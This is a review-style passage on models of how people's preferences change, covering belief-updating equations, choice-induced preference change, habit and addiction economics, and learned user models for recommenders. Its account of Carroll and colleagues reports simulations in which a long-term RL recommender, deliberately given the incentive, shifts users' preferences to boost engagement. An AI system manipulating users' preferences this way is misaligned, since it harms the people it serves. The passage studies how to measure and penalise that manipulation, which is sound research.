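Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, apply biased assimilation to preferences. As in the models from Curmei and colleagues, the preference p and each item q are lists of numbers, and their product p·q is the user's rating. Dean and Morgenstern scale each list to length 1, so ratings lie between −1 and 1. After each item, the preference becomes

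pₜ + η(pₜ·qₜ)qₜ, rescaled to length 1

where η is the step size. An item the user likes pulls the preference towards it, and an item the user dislikes pushes it away. If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the rating a changes as

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻²ᵗ × (1/a₀² − 1)

(The proposition states half this exponent, but the proof has the right one.) With η = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.20 reaches 0.47 after ten showings and 0.99 after forty, while a user who starts at −0.20 reaches −0.47 and then −0.99. Mere exposure at the same rate would move the second user up to 0.58 after ten showings, so the two models predict opposite changes for people who start out mildly hostile.

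If everyone sees the same item, the population splits into two opposite camps. Earlier work by Hązła and colleagues found that this happens even when the shared content is random. With personalised recommendations, each user's tastes instead converge on the item they are shown, so people with varied tastes end up clustered around the few items in the catalogue. A recommender can then easily get high ratings just by finding something the user likes slightly and showing it repeatedly, while learning almost nothing about the user.

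Dean and Morgenstern therefore look for recommendations that keep a user's preference pₜ close to its initial value p₀. They choose at random among several items, with probabilities that make the items' pulls away from p₀ cancel out. Always showing the item nearest to p₀ would gradually pull the user's preference toward that item, unless it matched p₀ perfectly.

With only two features, a taste is a direction on a flat page. Suppose the nearest items lie 30° to either side of the user's taste. Showing only one of them moves the taste 30°. Showing each half the time keeps the taste near its original direction, because most of each item's pull is along that direction. If the items lie 60° to either side and each is still shown half the time, most of each item's pull is sideways. A small chance deviation then grows until the user's taste is about 90° from the original, and so unrelated to it.

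In general, p₀ must be the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, the direction in which the chosen mixture of items pulls hardest. This requires a catalogue rich enough to build p₀ by adding positive amounts of items (or of the opposites of items the user dislikes), without relying too heavily on items that point well away from it. For the full guarantee, the items in use must also not point away from each other or from p₀. The user must also become less responsive over time, with a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + s) for some large s. With a constant step size, the preference never settles, although it probably stays close to p₀ if the steps are small.

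Under these conditions, the total deviation from p₀ grows only with the logarithm of time, but this guarantee is weak in practice. In the 30° example, with the largest constant the proof allows, s would be in the hundreds of millions, and the bound would rule nothing out until the user had seen billions of items. Dean and Morgenstern say some of these requirements could be relaxed, and the 100 simulated runs they plot do converge. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, randomness also helps in a 2021 news recommendation model by Rossi and colleagues, where less random recommendations make users' opinions more polarised.

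The recommender also needs p₀. Dean and Morgenstern prove that noiseless ratings can determine it, at least locally, if the items shown cover every feature, but they leave noisy ratings to future work. They have no data from people, and they measure change from the user's starting point instead of from a baseline.

### Effort and persistence

None of these equations includes how hard the person is thinking, which is the main variable in the elaboration likelihood model. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this model in the 1980s. In it, people who are motivated and able to think about a message respond to the quality of its arguments. Others rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. The model predicts that changes of mind last longer when they come from effortful thinking.

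The theory only gives directions, so a modeller has to supply the numbers. One possible version is

immediate change = e × A + (1 − e) × C

Here e is effort, from 0 to 1, A is the push from the arguments (negative if they are bad enough to backfire) and C is the push from the cues. The modeller needs a way to estimate e from something observable, a way to score arguments and cues, and a decay rate that depends on e. Suppose two readers both move by 10 percentage points. The careful reader loses 1% of the remaining change each day, and the one who skimmed loses 10%. After 30 days, 7.4 points are left for the first reader and 0.4 for the second. These rates are invented, but they show how much the lasting change depends on the decay rate. A penalty on immediate change would be the same for both readers, while a penalty on the remaining change, summed over the month, would be almost three times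 as large for the careful reader.

Careful thought may make a new belief last by connecting it to many others. Network models of attitudes describe such connections with equations. *Theoretical Note* (Orr, Teti and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which each belief about a topic is either +1 or −1. Each link between two beliefs favours either agreement or disagreement, and a belief is more likely to flip if flipping would make it fit better with the beliefs it is linked to. In a simplified version, if the network has settled into a stable pattern, changing one belief has almost no effect on the rest, and that belief soon flips back. A single flip spreads only when about half of the beliefs already differ from the stable pattern.

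It may also matter which belief changes. Orr and colleagues discuss a 2017 simulation that pushed either the best-connected belief or the least-connected one towards +1. The sum of all the beliefs differed by about 2 points between the two conditions, but the sum varied so much from run to run (a standard deviation of nearly 8) that one could infer little about any one person from the difference. They point out that attitude researchers get most of their formal predictions from simulations like this one, whose results aren't guaranteed to hold in settings nobody has tried.

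### Change caused by one's own choices

People may also change their minds because of their own actions. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their attitudes, and they relieve the discomfort by changing those attitudes. A transition model could include this effect by raising the value of whatever the user picks by some amount κ and lowering the value of what they reject. Researchers have disputed whether κ is above zero since 2010.

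In the standard experiment, which dates from 1956, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank everything again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that this would happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Rankings are noisy, and a choice is a second measurement of the same preference. If someone chooses the item they had ranked lower, they probably ranked it too low, and it will tend to move up next time whether or not the choice changed their preference.

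The simplest illustration uses three items that someone has rated equally. Suppose the person picks A over B, then chooses between B and C. Researchers had expected an even split unless the first choice changed the person's preferences. But of the six possible orders of preference, only three put A above B, and only one of those puts B above C. With fixed preferences, the person should therefore choose B about a third of the time. In an experiment, four-year-olds chose B 37% of the time, which the researchers had taken as evidence of cognitive dissonance.

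Chen and Risen tested the argument by having a control group make the critical choice after the second ranking. In the first study, 80 students ranked 15 art prints. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places when the choice came before the second ranking and by 1.75 when it came after, a difference that was not significant. In a second study, where participants knew they would receive the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = 0.06), so about half of the apparent effect may have been real.

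*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) simulated participants with fixed preferences and found the same pattern. The simulation also produced larger apparent changes after hard choices than after easy ones, a difference that psychologists had regarded as a sign of dissonance.

Some of the replies concern the mathematics. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the experiment is flawed but show that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong in general, because a model can satisfy all the theorem's assumptions without producing the apparent change. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Sagarin and Skowronski showed that this artefact shrinks as choices become more random.

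Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by other researchers in which people's choices could not reveal their preferences. Participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but they were actually shown nonsense. They still came to like the destination they thought they had picked, and showed no such change when a computer picked for them.

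Choice seems to change preferences, but by less than psychologists used to think. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that avoided the artefact and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no sign of publication bias. Their estimate is better because it rests on far more data.

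The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) gave people lotteries for real money and, in the first round, paired certain lotteries with an obviously better or obviously worse alternative. Participants who had picked these lotteries in the first round chose them an average of 6.05 times out of 8 in the second, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. However, the first-round choices involved no trade-off, so they were not the kind of choice that dissonance theory is about.

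Chen and Risen's argument also applies to interaction logs. A click is a noisy sign of what someone already liked, so in a model trained on clicks, an existing preference could easily look like an effect of clicking.

### Observations that would separate the theories

The four belief equations predict different results in some simple experiments. In the table, averaging gives the initial belief three times the weight of each message, the Friedkin-Johnsen model uses the same weights as above, and biased assimilation uses k = 2.

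| Experiment | Bayesian | Averaging | Friedkin-Johnsen | Biased assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at 0.80 reads weak support (0.60) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Person at 0.70 reads balanced evidence (0.50) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Person at 0.50 reads an argument for (0.75), then one against (0.25) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Messages stop after a change | Belief stays | Belief stays | Belief drifts back | Belief stays |

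Changing the order of the arguments is an especially good test of biased assimilation. If the argument against comes first, the last forecast in the third row falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while the Friedkin-Johnsen forecast only moves from 0.48 to 0.52. Averaging and Friedkin-Johnsen are hard to tell apart until the messages stop, so an experiment needs to measure beliefs after the conversation ends to distinguish them.

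Researchers also have to measure how strong each message seems to its readers. Someone who takes a weak argument for a claim as a sign that no better one exists could lower their confidence in the claim and still be a perfect Bayesian. Researchers can partly check for this by showing the same message to people whose confidence starts at 0.50 and measuring how far it moves.

To test the elaboration likelihood model, researchers need to vary argument quality and readers' effort separately. They can vary effort by distracting some of the readers, which should make strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. To test the prediction about persistence, they would need to compare careful and distracted readers whose beliefs had initially moved equally far, and question them again weeks later. To test choice effects, experimenters can assign the choice at random while participants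 believe it is their own, or use Chen and Risen's control group, whose members choose only after the final rating.

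## Economic models of preferences that depend on past choices

Economists call preferences endogenous when they result partly from what a person has consumed, chosen or lived through. Textbook economics usually takes preferences as given and explains behaviour by prices and incomes. Habit and addiction are awkward cases for this approach because one day's consumption clearly affects the next day's. Economists disagree about whether to call this effect a change in preferences.

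### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. In their account, people want music appreciation rather than music itself, and they produce it from listening time and a stock of skill and experience called consumption capital. Listening adds to this stock, so each later hour of music yields more appreciation. Because appreciation then takes less time to produce, people consume more of it, as they would of anything else whose price had fallen.

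Suppose an hour of jazz gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 3, while an hour of television gives both 2. The beginner chooses television and the experienced listener chooses jazz, even though they have the same tastes.

With heroin, the process runs in reverse. Past euphoria uses up the capital, so each dose produces less euphoria. Someone determined to keep up nearly the same level of euphoria has to take more and more heroin, even as their euphoria falls.

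If a recommender plays someone jazz for a year and they start choosing it over everything else, a choice model fitted to their clicks will show a large change in preference. According to Stigler and Becker, the listener has built up capital, in the form of skill at appreciating jazz, while their tastes have stayed the same. A penalty on induced changes in taste would then be zero for every policy, as it is under pure hedonic adaptation. A designer can avoid this by counting the capital as part of the preference state, since it helps determine what the person wants to do at a given time. Stigler and Becker note that one could equally describe the capital as raising the marginal utility of listening time. The two descriptions predict the same clicks, so a designer would have to test the skill directly to separate it from taste.

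Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They defend it as a research strategy because an economist who assumes fixed tastes has to keep looking for the cause of a change in behaviour, instead of attributing it to a change in tastes and stopping there.

In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker later added a stock of social capital, which other people's influence builds up, and applied it to peer pressure and advertising. Other economists give institutions a more direct role. Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 survey that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and tastes as well as distributing goods. *Striving for Balance in Economics* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2016) describes an "enculturated actor", whose preferences depend on the social settings they have grown used to and on their culture's categories, identities and narratives. If this is right,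 a platform's rules, such as a public count of likes, could change what people want even if the recommendations stayed the same. A transition model whose only input is content would miss this effect. Comparing users of the same platform wouldn't reveal it either, because the rule applies to all of them.

### Habit and rational addiction

In the economist Robert Pollak's 1970 model of habit formation, the more of a good a person consumed in the previous period, the more of it they regard as necessary. An hour of video a day feels like too little to someone used to two hours but plenty to someone used to ten minutes. Pollak's consumers do not consider that watching more today will raise their needs tomorrow.

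Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that people do foresee this and plan for it. Past consumption builds up a stock S, which changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

where c is present consumption and δ is the speed at which the effects of past consumption wear off. (The full equation also lets people spend money to change the stock.) With δ = 0.3 per day, someone who watches an hour a day ends up with a stock of about 3.3, and loses half of it within two and a half days of stopping.

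Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. A larger stock makes further consumption more attractive. But each addition to the stock may also do more harm than the one before, and a person who looks ahead will hold back for that reason. Past use raises present demand only if

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. α_cS is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of consuming a little more, and −α_SS is how fast the value of adding to the stock falls as the stock grows.

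With δ = 0.3, α_cS = 0.4 and −α_SS = 0.3, the left side for a patient person (σ = 0.05) is 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26. This is less than 0.30, so past use lowers present demand. For a less patient person (σ = 0.25), the left side is 0.34, so past use raises demand. If the value of a further unit of consumption also falls by 1 for each unit consumed, an extra unit of stock lowers the patient person's consumption by about 0.06 and raises the other's by 0.05. The two people differ only in how much they care about the future. In a population with equal numbers of each, a model fitted to the average would show almost no habit.

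At very high discount rates, above 1.5 in this example, the steady level of consumption becomes unstable. Someone slightly above it consumes more and more, while someone slightly below it gradually moves towards quitting. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little. A small error in measuring the starting point can then reverse the forecast, as with the threshold in biased assimilation.

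Rational addiction models differ from models of simple habit by assuming that people plan ahead. If they do, news that cigarettes will cost more next year should make them smoke less now. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) fitted competing demand equations to data from a national health survey in the United States, and the results supported treating smoking as addictive. Studies of this kind can show that smokers take some account of the future, but they don't establish how much.

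### An experiment on social media use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and foresight in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. A randomly chosen quarter learned that they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a three-week period starting three weeks later. Separately, a random 60% got a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps.

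The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. In the three weeks after they ended, the same people still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less. They therefore retained about 34% and then 21% of the original reduction.

Allcott and colleagues describe this with a stock of past use that changes from one three-week period to the next:

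sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where x is use and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over. They estimate ρ at about 0.30, and find that each unit of stock raises use by 1.15. One extra minute a day for three weeks therefore adds 1.15 × 0.30, or about 0.34 minutes a day, in the next three weeks, and about 0.22 in the three weeks after that. (The paper gives 0.10 for the later period, which leaves out the effect of the extra use in between.)

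The experiment doesn't show what the stock consists of. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may learn how to use an app and then forget, or that their online friendships may lapse through neglect. If the stock consists of friendships, the change in a transition model is in the outside world, not in the preference state, though the interaction log would look the same.

In surveys, participants predicted the persistence of the effect fairly accurately. But they barely prepared for the payments, cutting their use by only about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. The model predicts a cut of 16 minutes a day for people who take habits fully into account. The participants seem to know about their habits but act as if they didn't, which makes them more like Pollak's consumers than Becker and Murphy's.

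The time limits were used to measure self-control. The model assumes that, in the moment, people act as if an hour on the apps were worth more than they had judged beforehand. People who foresee this should want to restrict themselves. In the final weeks, 78% of those with the time-limit tool still had limits tight enough to matter, although they received no reward for using them. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

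Habit should make the long-run effect of temptation larger than the immediate effect. According to the estimates, each minute of regular use sustains enough habit stock to add another 0.49 minutes, which in turn sustains more, so the total effect is nearly double. On this basis, Allcott and colleagues attribute 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, to self-control problems.

That figure depends heavily on the model. The model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. Under most of the alternative assumptions tested, self-control problems play an even larger role. The participants were volunteers at the start of a pandemic, and a follow-up by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), also called *Digital addiction*, notes that short videos have become far more popular since then. The follow-up also reports the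 model's estimates for individuals, in which self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The experiment also can't show whether the habit itself leaves people better or worse off. The model includes a term φs for the direct effect of past use on a person's welfare, such as lost peace of mind or closer contact with friends. Because this term depends only on past use, someone who ignores the future will make the same choices whether φ is positive or negative, so their choices can't reveal it. If the person looks ahead, φ affects what they do, but the data can't separate it from how much they like the apps in general.

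Stigler and Becker proposed a way to tell good habits from bad ones by behaviour alone. In their theory, demand responds much less to price for a harmfully addictive good than for a beneficially addictive one. Participants cut their social media use by 39% when offered $2.50 for each hour they gave up, so by this test social media would look beneficial. But the theory assumes that people carry out their own plans, and the demand for time limits suggests that many participants didn't.

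Surveys give some of the missing information. The people who were paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and anxiety did not change significantly. These answers cover only a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about φ over years of use.

### Engagement when preferences are inconsistent

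Most platforms record what users did but not what they had planned to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this can badly mislead even a platform designed only to make its users happy. The paper compares such a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest had been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

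Their model divides the user into an impulsive part, "system 1", and a thoughtful part, "system 2". After each item, system 1 moves straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. After each item, system 2 still wants to continue with probability q. Each item is worth v on average until system 2 has had enough, and nothing after that. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

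An average session then contains 1/(1 − q) items the user wants and p/(1 − p) they don't. Suppose v = 4 and W = 1. A user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 sees five wanted items and one unwanted item, for a net benefit of 5 × 3 − 1 = 14. A user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 sees two wanted items and four unwanted ones, for a net benefit of 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Both sessions last six items on average, and swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so the platform couldn't tell these users apart however many sessions it recorded.

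If the platform makes its content more tempting for the user with q = 0.8, so that p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average session grows from 6 items to 14, but the benefit falls from 14 to 6. If p rises above about 0.94, the expected benefit becomes negative, and the user stops visiting, because system 2 decides whether to visit at all. Engagement therefore keeps rising with p until the user suddenly quits. Raising q instead would also have lengthened sessions, but it would have made the user better off.

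In this example, what the user wants from the content doesn't change. Under a standard choice model, however, the longer sessions would imply that the user had come to value the content more. A penalty based on that model would punish the platform for a preference change that never happened. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of additional data would help. One source would be asking some users, at the end of a session, whether they had meant to stop earlier.

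### What it takes to steer a recommender

Users who know that a system learns from their clicks can also choose those clicks strategically. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they must think for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a user's system 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 decides how long to spend on it. Item a holds everyone's attention longer, but some users get more out of item b. The recommender maximises engagement, so it keeps offering a unless these users turn it down often enough to show what kind of user they are.

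Turning a down has a cost, because the user would have got something out of it. If a is worth r(a) to the user and b is worth r(b), and the other users' behaviour pulls the system strongly towards a, it pays to refuse only if the user plans over a horizon longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If b is worth 1 and a is worth 0.8, the user has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If a is worth 0.95, this rises to 20 steps. Users who don't look that far ahead open a every time, and the system keeps recommending it.

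A button for expressing disinterest shortens the horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because users can send the message without giving up as much of the content. Suppose a holds attention for twice as long as b, and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 0.1. In the example with a at 0.8, the horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

Shirali makes the strong assumptions that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the system knows their strategies. But Shirali also cites experiments in which people did adjust their behaviour to influence later recommendations. This is a problem for the usual baseline of random recommendations. A random recommender doesn't learn from users' choices, so users have no reason to adjust their behaviour to influence it, and they will open items that they would refuse from a system that learns. Someone comparing logs from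 the two systems could mistake this difference in strategy for an induced change in preferences. Asking users why they skipped an item and how much they valued the items they opened would help.

### Choosing one's own preferences

People sometimes set out to change what they like, for instance by deciding to take an interest in a partner's hobby. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, treat this as a choice between worldviews, where a worldview determines how much satisfaction a person gets from each activity. In each period the person picks a worldview for the next one, or a mixture of several. In the simplest case, and with different letters, they pick the one with the highest value of

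f × U(new, x) + (1 − f) × U(current, x)

where x is what they would do if they held the new worldview, and U is the satisfaction that x brings when judged by the new worldview or the current one. The weight f is their "mindset flexibility".

Suppose someone enjoys the news at 0.5 and sport at 0.2, but would enjoy sport at 0.9 if they became a sports fan. Staying the same is worth 0.5. If they give their future preferences a weight of f = 0.6, becoming a fan is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so they switch. With f = 0.3, it is worth 0.41, so they stay as they are. The choice is limited because people judge a new worldview partly by the standards of the one they already hold.

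Bernheim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently inflexible person never leaves a worldview under which they get more out of their favourite activity than they would get out of the same activity under any other worldview. In other cases, people change in stages, because each partial step makes the next one more acceptable. People who expect every change to be their last can move through several worldviews but never return to one they have left. The operant conditioning rule from Curmei and colleagues instead produces endless cycles, so long records of individual users could help to distinguish the theories. However, the proof requires the available activities to stay the same, and a recommender keeps changing them.

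In this model, a recommender can change people's preferences without persuading them of anything. If it finds sports coverage good enough that a fan's enjoyment would be 1.3, becoming a fan is worth 0.53 even to the person with f = 0.3, who now switches. An interaction log would record the switch but not the reason for it, since a flexible person with modest expectations and an inflexible one with high expectations can make the same switch. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask people how satisfied they expect to be and how they would judge their new tastes by their present standards. With simulated users, the researcher can set these numbers directly, as Carroll and colleagues did when they used this theory as the ground truth for testing a model learned from clicks.

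## Learning preference dynamics from interaction records

The transition models described so far are all hand-written equations. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn from interaction logs how preferences change, so that companies could forecast how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it. They tested the method only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew, so the results show how well it recovers those preferences from clicks but not whether it would work on people.

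### Inferring preferences from clicks

Carroll and colleagues describe the user with a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for processes that researchers can observe only indirectly. The user has an internal state z, which includes their preference state θ and anything else that affects their future behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to show next. At each step the recommender shows a slate s, the user picks an item x, and the internal state changes according to a transition model:

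P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ)

The next state depends only on the present state and the slate. Earlier events still matter indirectly, because the recommender may use the whole history to choose the slate.

Someone who knew both the transition model and the choice model could estimate a user's preferences with Bayes' rule. They would start with a probability for each possible state, raise the probabilities of the states that best explain the user's click, use the transition model to project the probabilities forward one step, and repeat. No other method could extract more information about the user's preferences from the same log. Carroll and colleagues could do this calculation because they wrote the rules for their simulated users, and they compared their network with this "oracle".

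For real users, nobody knows the transition model or even what z contains. The network therefore predicts a probability distribution over the user's next preferences directly from the log, without estimating z. It is a tiny two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Logs don't contain preferences, so there are no correct answers to train the network on. Instead, the choice model converts the network's output into a prediction of the next click:

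P(x | slate, log) = Σ P(x | θ, slate) × P(θ | log), summed over all possible preferences θ

Suppose a slate is half politics and half sport. According to the choice model, someone who prefers politics clicks on it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers sport clicks on politics 27% of the time. If the network gives an 80% chance that this user prefers politics, the predicted probability of a click on politics is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.64. Training then raises the network's estimate that users with similar logs prefer politics if this user clicks on politics, and lowers it if the user clicks on sport.

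The network's output counts as an estimate of preferences only because of the choice model. Carroll and colleagues assume they know this model and use the logit rule. They considered learning it from the log too, but say the standard algorithm for learning both models at once requires linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables, and they don't expect either condition to hold for real people.

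### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

Once trained, the network can stand in for a user. The simulation starts from a real log and repeats four steps:

1. The network turns the log into a distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate.
3. The simulation draws a click at random, using the probabilities from the network and the choice model.
4. It adds the slate and the click to the log, as if they had really happened.

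Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step. After the first few steps, the log consists mostly of events that only the new policy would produce, which may be very different from the training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough to deal with this, since they usually come from many versions of a recommender.

This forecast starts from the user as they are today. If the old recommender has already pushed someone to an extreme, a new one that keeps them there will appear to change nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate what the user's preferences would have been if a different policy had been in place from the first day.

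They use two more networks for this. The first learns to predict a user's first click from their later ones, which gives an estimate of their initial preferences. Bayes' rule then adds the evidence from the first click itself. The second network takes this estimate and learns to reproduce the user's actual clicks from the beginning. To simulate the alternative past, the second network starts from the same estimate with an empty log and goes through the four steps under the comparison policy.

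The first network passes on only the initial preferences and not the rest of the internal state, so two users with the same tastes but different expectations about their feeds would get the same forecast. The full procedure also remains untested. In the experiments, the comparison policy always showed the same even mix of content, so Carroll and colleagues could train a network to output preferences under that mix directly, without simulating any clicks.

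### Natural preference shifts

The comparison policy is a random recommender, and Carroll and colleagues call the changes users would undergo with it "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would compare users with people who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect such data, so they use random recommendations, which at least stop the recommender from selecting what people see. This is a rough substitute, because a random feed still reflects whatever is in the catalogue, and few people would choose to read one.

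The distance is the gap in engagement value described earlier, added up over the whole run:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·θₜ − xₜ·θ′ₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks under the system's policy, θₜ is the user's preference at that time, and θ′ₜ is the comparison preference. The penalised objective subtracts two such distances from engagement, one measured from the user's initial preferences and the other from their natural preferences. The equal weighting in the experiments corresponds to subtracting a third of each. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as hedging their bets about how much induced change should cost. (The training procedure as printed adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward induced change.)

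### The experiment

In the simulation, preferences and items are both directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if they are opposite. All users start with preferences around 130°. Their preferences change according to an adapted version of the theory of chosen preferences, in which users prefer to like what they expect the feed to offer.

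Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate these users. Users are most consistent in choosing what they value when their preferences are near 270° (β = 4), with a smaller peak in consistency at 80° (β = 1). More consistent users produce more engagement, so the recommender can increase engagement by moving users' preferences to 270°. Under random recommendations, preferences drift towards 80° instead.

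The data consisted of 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. In half of them, the recommender showed the even mix of content 80% of the time, so the training set included plenty of data from a policy very close to the baseline. A commercial platform's logs would probably contain far less such data.

On the test trajectories, the network predicted the next preferences about as well as the oracle. It also forecast well how a whole population would change under random recommendations. It was somewhat worse at estimating what a particular user's preferences would have been if that user had seen random recommendations from the start, an estimate the penalty relies on.

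Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise reward. Some were short-sighted and considered only the next choice, while others maximised the total reward over the whole run. The table shows the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and the scores came from the oracle. The last row is the first row minus the third.

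| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| Distance from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

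The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it led users to choose things they would have slightly disliked without its influence. With the penalty, the distance from natural preferences fell from 8.58 to 0.71.

Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalised recommender's higher sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the recommender was trained to maximise that sum. Its items scored higher under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28), so the measured distance from initial preferences was negative and that part of the penalty became a bonus.

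### Estimated and true scores

On a real platform, the learned model would have to replace the simulated users and the oracle used in that table, both by providing users for the recommender to train on and by calculating the scores. Carroll and colleagues tested both uses. The next table compares true and estimated scores for the long-term recommenders, with distances calculated as before.

| Recommender | True distance from natural preferences | Estimated distance | True sum | Estimated sum |
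|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated users | 8.58 | 3.53 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on the simulated users | 0.71 | 1.54 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the simulated users, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 16.05. This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it means a recommender could learn to avoid large shifts without experimenting on its users.

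The estimates of induced change were much less accurate. The learned model underestimated the true distance from natural preferences by 59% and 39% for the two recommenders without a penalty, and overestimated the small distances for the penalised ones. Its estimates could still be used to distinguish a manipulative recommender from a gentle one, but a designer who relied on them to decide how much engagement to give up would underestimate the harm done by the worst policies.

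Carroll and colleagues say that the estimated scores rank the recommenders in the same order as the true scores. This holds when comparing penalised with unpenalised recommenders, but the order of the two penalised ones is reversed. The one trained on the learned model has the higher estimated sum and the lower true sum. The gap is small, but it is in the direction one would expect when the same model is used both to train a recommender and to evaluate it.

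They also tested the effect of assuming a wrong choice model by changing how β varies around the circle. Preference predictions stayed close to the oracle's, although larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted clicks less accurately, and since clicks are observable, a designer could compare candidate models this way. But the test was mild, because the assumed model still had the correct logit form and only the predictions were tested, not the recommenders that would train on them. The test also required users to pick something from every slate, whereas real users often pick nothing.

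### Forecasts checked against real users

As of December 2026, no published report seems to describe a deployed AI system that penalises predicted changes in its users' preferences, although a company could be using such a penalty without disclosing it. Researchers have used parts of the method separately, usually to improve recommendations or to test them with fewer resources.

Many recommenders already account for changing tastes because doing so helps them predict the next click. Lankireddy and colleagues note in their review that this leaves the recommendations' effect on those tastes unclear. Besides the work of Carroll and colleagues, they discuss one other attempt to learn preference change from data, *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023). It tracks shifts such as a reader's sudden loss of interest in children's books. According to Lankireddy and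 colleagues, it deals mainly with shifts with outside causes, which belong in the baseline.

The best test of a learned user model on real people comes from Google. YouTube Music asks new users to choose some artists they like, and *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) models how they respond. One neural network generates realistic musical tastes, and another predicts whether a user with those tastes will select each artist and when they will stop. The researchers trained the networks on logs from an old policy for choosing which artists to show, then used them to forecast the effect of a new one.

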